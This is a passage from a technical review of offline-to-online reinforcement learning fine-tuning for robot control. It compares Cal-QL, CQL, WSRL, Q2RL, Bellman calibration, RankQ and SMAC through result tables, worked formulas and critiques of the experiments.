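| Medium maze, diverse | 65 → 98 | 70 → 92 | 75 → 98 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Medium maze, play | 62 → 98 | 72 → 94 | 54 → 97 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
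| Kitchen, partial | 71 → 75 | 40 → 60 | 67 → 79 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 56 → 50 | 48 → 48 | 38 → 80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen, complete | 13 → 34 | 57 → 50 | 22 → 68 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Turn a pen | 55 → 13 | 88 → 92 | 79 → 99 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Open a door | 22 → 88 | 41 → 88 | 35 → 92 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Move a ball | 6 → 69 | 6 → 45 | 3 → 98 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
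| Pick and place | 50 → 97 | 49 → 81 | 49 → 99 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Average | 42 → 71 | 50 → 69 | 44 → 90 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL and CQL have similar average scores before fine-tuning, so the floor's benefit appears mainly once new data arrive. Of the ten methods compared, Cal-QL had the best final score on nine tasks, including ties, and the lowest regret on eight. The results are averages over six runs, and the tables give no error bars.

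The pen task accounts for much of Cal-QL's lead over CQL. Without it, the difference in average final score falls from 19 points to 12. CQL's score on this task fell from 55 to 13 and had not recovered by the end of fine-tuning. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) would call this loss "forgetting" if recovery were nearly impossible. It uses "unlearning" for an initial drop that may be temporary. A value scale that is too low may not be the only cause of the drop, since Tarasov and colleagues also struggled to get CQL to work with the robotic hand.

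Conservatism still matters during fine-tuning. When Nakamoto and colleagues trained with CQL offline and then dropped its penalty, the average score fell from 42 to 29. This method also had no floor, so its values could start too low and then become too high for untried actions.

Cal-QL has performed less well in later tests. For example, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that fine-tuning with it made policies worse on two kitchen tasks with different datasets.

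### Narrow and diverse data

Cal-QL should help most when CQL's values fall below the behaviour policy's returns. To see when this happens, Nakamoto and colleagues compared two datasets for the medium maze. They made the narrow one with a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. The diverse one was a standard dataset with many starts and goals.

With the narrow data, CQL's values were much too low. They rose when fine-tuning began, but the policy's performance dropped and did not recover. Cal-QL's performance did not drop, and its floor was active for many more of the recorded steps than with the diverse data. With the diverse data, the floor was almost never active, and the two methods had similar values and performance.

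Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the low values to the network's approximation errors, which are more likely to push values below the behaviour policy's returns when the data are narrow. The formula for CQL's minimum suggests that the penalty itself also lowers values more when the data are narrow. In the two-action example, the policy's average value falls by 1.78α when the data contain the actions in a 90:10 ratio, but by 24.3α when the ratio is 99:1. In practice, the difference would probably be smaller, because the penalty also draws the policy towards the recorded actions.

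CQL showed no initial unlearning on the standard maze datasets, which are broad. Cal-QL's final scores on the two large mazes were still 8 and 14 points higher than CQL's. Preventing initial unlearning cannot explain these gains, although a better value scale might have helped later in fine-tuning.

### Estimating the reference value

Some datasets contain no complete episodes from which to calculate a return-to-go, so Nakamoto and colleagues tested estimated reference values on the kitchen tasks. They trained a separate network to predict the recorded returns and used its predictions in place of the observed returns. Performance hardly changed, and they conclude that errors in the reference values do little harm. However, the predictions were a good approximation of the observed returns, so the test did not measure what happens when the reference values are far too high or too low.

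They also had to estimate the floor on 15 datasets for simulated running, hopping and walking, where the recorded episodes did not end in a final state. To avoid untried actions, they trained the reference Q-function with the next action in the data instead of the highest-valued one. On these tasks, the average score rose from 0.60 to 0.90 with Cal-QL and from 0.66 to 0.96 with CQL. CQL also had lower regret on 13 of the 15 datasets, and its average regret was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for Cal-QL. The floor may have been unnecessary on these tasks or less accurate than observed returns, but the experiment does not show which.

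## Other ways to put value estimates on the scale of returns

Cal-QL's floor keeps the conservative penalty from pushing a policy's values below the returns in the data. Later experiments have tested whether this is enough to protect a policy when online fine-tuning begins. Some compare Cal-QL with methods that have no floor and instead change how values differ between actions.

### Repeating the Cal-QL experiments

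In *RankQ*, Choi and Xu (2026) ran the code released by Nakamoto and colleagues and could not reproduce the published results. Both CQL and Cal-QL varied widely between runs on several tasks. Across the four mazes and three robotic-hand tasks, the average final success rate was 89% for Cal-QL and 77% for CQL, compared with 96% and 76% in the original paper. The advantage of Cal-QL's floor shrank from 20 points to 12. On one large maze, CQL did better than Cal-QL, 83% to 68%.

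CQL's collapse on the pen task did not recur either, and its success rate rose from 53% to 82%. These figures are averages over only three runs, and Choi and Xu changed some training settings on the other two hand tasks to keep training stable.

### Does Cal-QL still unlearn?

Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, state that Cal-QL can still unlearn its offline training when it moves online. They compared it with a cloned policy, which imitates the recorded actions, and with two methods explained below, WSRL and Q2RL. None of the methods kept the offline data during fine-tuning. The table shows success rates in per cent after the given number of online steps.

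| Method | Pen: 0, 150,000, 300,000 | Door: 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 | Kitchen: 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, not fine-tuned | 90 | 50 | 69 |
| CQL | 70, 12, 5 | 0, 2, 31 | 0, 0, 6 |
| Cal-QL | 71, 87, 93 | 0, 0, 15 | 7, 19, 23 |
| WSRL | 78, 92, 98 | 91, 98, 100 | 31, 65, 64 |
| Q2RL | 88, 91, 93 | 55, 73, 87 | 85, 87, 91 |

These numbers show unlearning for CQL on the pen task, but not for Cal-QL, whose success rate rose from 71% to 93%. Cal-QL did badly on the other two tasks, but the table omits its scores on them before fine-tuning, and it may have had little to unlearn. When a real robot had to insert a peg into a board, Cal-QL succeeded in only 10% to 20% of trials after offline training alone, while the cloned policy succeeded in 70%.

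The data may explain these failures. The kitchen dataset had only 19 demonstrations, all successful, and the peg data also came from successful demonstrations. Cal-QL's floor is then the return of a person who always succeeds, which is too high for a learned policy that often fails. Without failed attempts, the data also contain little evidence about which actions to avoid.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that pretrain with Cal-QL and then switch to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online method that trains the policy to choose actions with high Q-values while keeping some randomness. SAC has no penalty on untried actions. In *SMAC*, De Lara and Shkurti (2026) found that performance fell sharply after the switch in three of the four tasks where they used Cal-QL. In Choi and Xu's large mazes, the switch reduced success rates of 30% and 25% to zero, while keeping Cal-QL's loss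 during fine-tuning raised them to 68% and 74%.

The floor alone is therefore not enough. This agrees with Nakamoto and colleagues' analysis, which requires conservative values as well as a floor. SAC has no penalty to keep values conservative. In de Lara and Shkurti's kitchen task, keeping the penalty by training Cal-QL with its own loss avoided the sharp drop, but performance improved slowly.

### Warm-start reinforcement learning

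Warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL) tries to make the switch safe without keeping the offline data. It has three steps:

1. Pretrain a policy and a Q-function offline with Cal-QL.
2. Run the pretrained policy without updating it, and store the results as the first online data.
3. Discard the offline dataset and continue with an online method such as SAC.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, the 2024 paper that introduced WSRL, attributes unlearning to a mismatch between the offline data and the situations the policy meets online. The mismatch makes the Q-function diverge when fine-tuning begins. According to the paper, retaining offline data helps mainly by preventing this divergence, and a few warm-up rollouts can do the same by recalibrating the Q-function to the new data.

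In Dodeja and colleagues' tests, WSRL outperformed Cal-QL on all three tasks. The test conditions favoured WSRL, which is designed to work without the offline data that Cal-QL normally retains. WSRL's perfect score on the door task also overstates its practical value, because videos showed that it had learned movements that exploited the simulator and would not work on a real hand.

De Lara and Shkurti's results suggest that a warm-up is not always enough. They collected 5,000 steps with the pretrained policy before fine-tuning and drew half of each later training batch from the offline data, but Cal-QL's performance still dropped in three of four tasks. They also trained on a door dataset of more than 10 million samples, and all the offline methods started with strong, fairly similar performance. The older methods' performance could still drop sharply online, so poor coverage of the task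 in the offline data probably does not fully explain the drops.

### Values from a cloned policy's returns

Dodeja and colleagues' own method, Q2RL, sets the level of the values by direct measurement. It runs the cloned policy for 50 or 100 episodes in simulation and trains a network to predict the discounted return from each state, V(s). It then estimates the value of each action from how likely the cloned policy is to choose it:

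Q(s, a) = V(s) + ln π(a) + H

Here π(a) is the action's probability and H is the policy's entropy, which equals the average of −ln π(a) over actions drawn from the policy. The last two terms therefore cancel on average, so the average Q-value equals V(s).

Suppose the average return from a state is 10, and the policy chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. The formula gives the actions values of 10.28 and 8.89, whose weighted average is 10. The values differ by ln 4, or about 1.39, because the first action is four times as likely, and they would differ by the same amount whether the actions' true returns differed by 0.1 or by 5. The formula therefore puts the average value on the scale of returns but leaves the differences on the scale of log probabilities.

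During fine-tuning, Q2RL keeps one copy of this Q-function frozen and trains another. In each state, the frozen copy scores the cloned policy's action, the trained copy scores the new policy's action, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. This comparison works only if the two copies use the same scale.

On real robots, Q2RL raised the success rate from 70% to 100% for inserting a peg, from 20% to 75% for assembling a pipe and from 35% to 70% for sorting parts into a tray, with 20 trials per task. In simulation, starting the trained copy from the estimated values worked about as well as starting it from random ones, as long as the frozen copy was still used to choose between actions. The frozen estimates therefore seem to matter more than a well-scaled start for the trained copy. An added loss that keeps the new policy close to the cloned one probably also helps prevent unlearning.

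### Bellman calibration

A developer can also correct the scale of a finished value function, much as Platt scaling corrects a finished ranker. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) call a value function v Bellman calibrated if, for every predicted value c,

c = average of (reward + γ × v(next state)), over all states with v(state) = c

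The average assumes that the policy under evaluation chooses the actions. The condition is the weaker, statistical form of calibration used in ranking, with a training target replacing the click. Unlike Cal-QL's floor, it rules out values that are too high as well as too low. For example, if every value is one million and γ is 0.99, the right-hand side is about 10,000 lower than the left.

As with click predictions, giving every state the same value can satisfy the condition without distinguishing good states from bad ones. The condition also does not guarantee the right level when the data have gaps. Suppose the data cover only one state, which earns nothing but leads to another that earns 1 per step forever. A value of 0 everywhere satisfies the condition, but the first state is worth 99.

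Van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound that separates these problems:

error in the values ≤ √C / (1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error)

The constant C is 1 if following the policy leaves the distribution of states unchanged, and it grows when the policy leads to states that are rare in the data. The refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible conversion of the original predictions, so it measures information missing from those predictions. If γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the factor in front is 100, so a small calibration error can accompany a large error in the values.

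The correction fits a one-dimensional map g from the old predictions to new ones:

1. Freeze the value function and start with the map g(v) = v.
2. For each recorded step, calculate a target, the reward plus γ times the mapped value of the next state.
3. Fit a new map from the frozen predictions to these targets, using binning or isotonic regression.
4. Recalculate the targets with the new map and repeat.

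The method has to repeat the correction because the targets depend on the values being corrected. Suppose a group of states has a predicted value of 2, gives a reward of 0.5 per step and always leads back to itself, with γ = 0.9. Its true value is 5. The first round raises the prediction to 2.3, the second to 2.57 and the twentieth to about 4.6. If another policy collected the data, the method also adjusts the targets for the difference in action probabilities.

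Van der Laan and Kallus recommend a hybrid that uses isotonic regression once to choose the bins and then updates only the average in each bin. They can prove bounds on both the calibration error and the error in the values because the bins stay fixed.

They tested the maps on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 11 policies and 20 random splits of the data. For each combination of policy and split, they trained a Q-function with 1,000 updates, froze it and fitted the maps on separate data. The hybrid reduced calibration error by 21%, or by 23% according to an estimate that corrects for bias. It increased the average squared difference between the Q-values and their targets by 0.2% and reduced the error in a policy's estimated return by 2%. Linear maps and plain isotonic regression could make the results worse.

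Better calibration therefore barely improved accuracy. Most of the squared error probably came from random variation in the targets and from differences between actions with the same predicted value, which no single map can separate.

The gain was larger when scale was the main source of error. In one simulation where the rewards changed by a fixed formula after training, a linear map fitted to only 100 recent steps reduced the squared error in the values by 37%. On Hopper, a Q-function trained with 100 updates also became considerably more accurate after calibration.

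Van der Laan and Kallus did not fine-tune a policy with the calibrated values, so their results do not show whether the method prevents unlearning. Binned values would also be awkward for robot control, because policies with continuous actions usually learn by moving in the direction that increases the Q-value, and there is no such direction within a bin, where the value is constant.

### Ranking the actions

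The need for a direction suggests a different approach. Adding a constant to all the values in a state changes their level but not the direction in which the policy moves. Choi and Xu's method, RankQ, concentrates on that direction. It adds a ranking loss to the usual squared error:

ln(1 + exp(Q(s, worse action) − Q(s, better action)))

RankQ uses RankNet's pairwise loss with states in place of queries. For successful episodes, it ranks the recorded action highest, followed by a slightly altered version, a more heavily altered version, and a random action. It also ranks the recorded action above an action taken from another state. For failed episodes, RankQ only ranks the recorded action above a random one, whereas CQL and Cal-QL raise the values of all recorded actions, including those that led to failure.

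Adding the same constant to every value leaves the ranking loss unchanged, so this loss does not determine their absolute level. Only the squared error fits the values to returns, as in Sculley's combined regression and ranking. The table shows success rates in per cent before and after fine-tuning in Choi and Xu's experiments.

| Task | CQL | Cal-QL | RankQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, play | 82 → 98 | 72 → 98 | 75 → 98 |
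| Medium maze, diverse | 67 → 98 | 82 → 96 | 67 → 96 |
| Large maze, play | 28 → 83 | 37 → 68 | 37 → 91 |
| Large maze, diverse | 10 → 21 | 18 → 74 | 22 → 85 |
| Turn a pen | 53 → 82 | 75 → 99 | 5 → 97 |
| Open a door | 7 → 92 | 7 → 93 | 0 → 99 |
| Move a ball | 0 → 63 | 0 → 94 | 0 → 93 |

RankQ clearly beat Cal-QL on the large mazes and roughly matched it on most other tasks. On the pen task, however, it began fine-tuning with a 5% success rate, compared with 75% for Cal-QL. The similar final scores don't reflect this disadvantage, which would matter on a real robot.

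RankQ's largest gains came with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Choi and Xu collected 200 attempts by the pretrained model on each task, trained offline on them, and then allowed 800 online attempts. WSRL got 200 extra attempts for its warm-up.

| Task | Pretrained model | Cal-QL | WSRL | RankQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot onto plate | 73.5 | 33.0 → 73.7 | 58.3 → 75.7 | 89.7 → 93.0 |
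| Stack cubes | 24.0 | 8.8 → 29.7 | 28.7 → 26.0 | 70.7 → 94.0 |
| Spoon into bowl | 20.5 | 5.3 → 20.8 | 9.3 → 39.3 | 47.8 → 80.0 |

Cal-QL made the pretrained model worse before any online training, while RankQ improved it. Much of RankQ's advantage therefore came from learning more from the offline data rather than from avoiding a drop at the start of fine-tuning. About four fifths of the recorded attempts at the two harder tasks failed, so a method that favours every recorded action learns from many bad examples.

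With more data, the difference was smaller. After training on 800 recorded attempts and many more online ones, RankQ stacked cubes in simulation with a success rate 13.7 percentage points above Cal-QL's. On a real robot, the fully trained versions of RankQ and Cal-QL each succeeded in 61 of 72 trials. An earlier version of RankQ, which Choi and Xu chose because the final one had learned to drop the cube from a height, succeeded in 64. The three-trial difference could easily be chance, but both RankQ versions completed the task faster than Cal-QL.

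### Matching the slope to the data

De Lara and Shkurti's method, SMAC, controls how the Q-value changes as the action changes. It builds on a property of the best policy under SAC's objective, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / α), where α sets the amount of randomness. Taking the logarithm and then the slope with respect to the action gives

slope of Q(s, a) = α × slope of ln π(a)

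SMAC estimates the slope on the right from the data and penalises the squared difference between the two sides. The estimate comes from a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, which De Lara and Shkurti train to focus on actions from high-return episodes. Another network learns a separate α for each state.

Suppose the good actions in a state follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If α is 0.1, SMAC favours values of the form c − 5(a − 0.3)². The value at 0.8 is 1.25 below the peak, which gives the policy a clear direction back towards actions that worked. The penalty does not determine c or, because α is learned, the steepness of the curve. As with RankQ, the squared error has to tie the values to returns.

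The table shows regret during fine-tuning, defined here as the average gap between an agent's reward and the best reward any agent achieved on the task. Numbers can be compared only within a row. TD3+BC is another online method, which also trains the policy to imitate the data. De Lara and Shkurti used CQL where complete returns were unavailable, presumably for their hopping and walking tasks, which the table omits.

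| Task | Cal-QL, then SAC | SMAC, then SAC | Cal-QL, then TD3+BC | SMAC, then TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 134.5 | 50.3 | 140.8 | 72.3 |
| Kitchen | 467.1 | 131.4 | 256.6 | 262.2 |
| Pen | 8.0 | 5.3 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ball | 98.1 | 62.8 | 99.1 | 84.9 |

SMAC had lower regret than Cal-QL on all four tasks with SAC, and its performance did not drop when fine-tuning began. On the kitchen task, Cal-QL's regret was much lower with TD3+BC and matched SMAC's, so its poor result with SAC came partly from combining incompatible methods. SMAC's offline training takes about twice as long as Cal-QL's, but doubling Cal-QL's offline training on the kitchen task did not close the gap. SMAC also uses a different optimiser, Muon. It did worse with the usual optimiser, but switching the other methods to Muon did not make their transfer stable.

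De Lara and Shkurti explain the drops by where good policies lie in the space of network weights. They mixed the weights from before and after fine-tuning in different proportions and measured the reward of each mixture. With SAC fine-tuning in the kitchen, the mixtures performed badly for Cal-QL but not for SMAC. When Cal-QL kept its own loss during fine-tuning, the mixtures performed well. This fits the pattern of drops, but training need not follow a straight line between the two sets of weights, and values on the wrong scale could also cause a low-reward region.

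### Whether scale or shape explains the gains

RankQ and SMAC both outperform Cal-QL on some tasks without using a floor, and their added losses do not depend on the level of the values. This suggests that their advantage comes mainly from the shape of the Q-function, meaning how its values differ between actions. Choi and Xu's control experiments on stacking cubes support this. They tested one version of CQL with RankQ's smoother loss function and another that applied CQL's penalty only to successful episodes. Both stayed near the pretrained model's success rate, and removing RankQ's comparisons with actions from other states caused a large drop.

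An indirect effect on scale is still possible. The slope of RankQ's loss falls from 0.5 when two values are equal to 0.05 when the better action leads by 3, so the loss largely stops changing the values once the order is clear. The slope in the simplest version of CQL stays constant, which can push the values far below the returns. Neither Choi and Xu nor de Lara and Shkurti report how closely their learned values matched the returns their policies received.

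A good shape after offline training is not always enough for fine-tuning either. When Choi and Xu pretrained with RankQ and switched to SAC, success on the large mazes fell to zero, as it did with Cal-QL. SMAC's performance did not collapse after the switch to SAC, but de Lara and Shkurti did not test it on these mazes. Adding Cal-QL's floor to RankQ, and subtracting a constant from a finished RankQ or SMAC Q-function before fine-tuning, would help separate the explanations. If scale matters little for these methods, neither change should have much effect.
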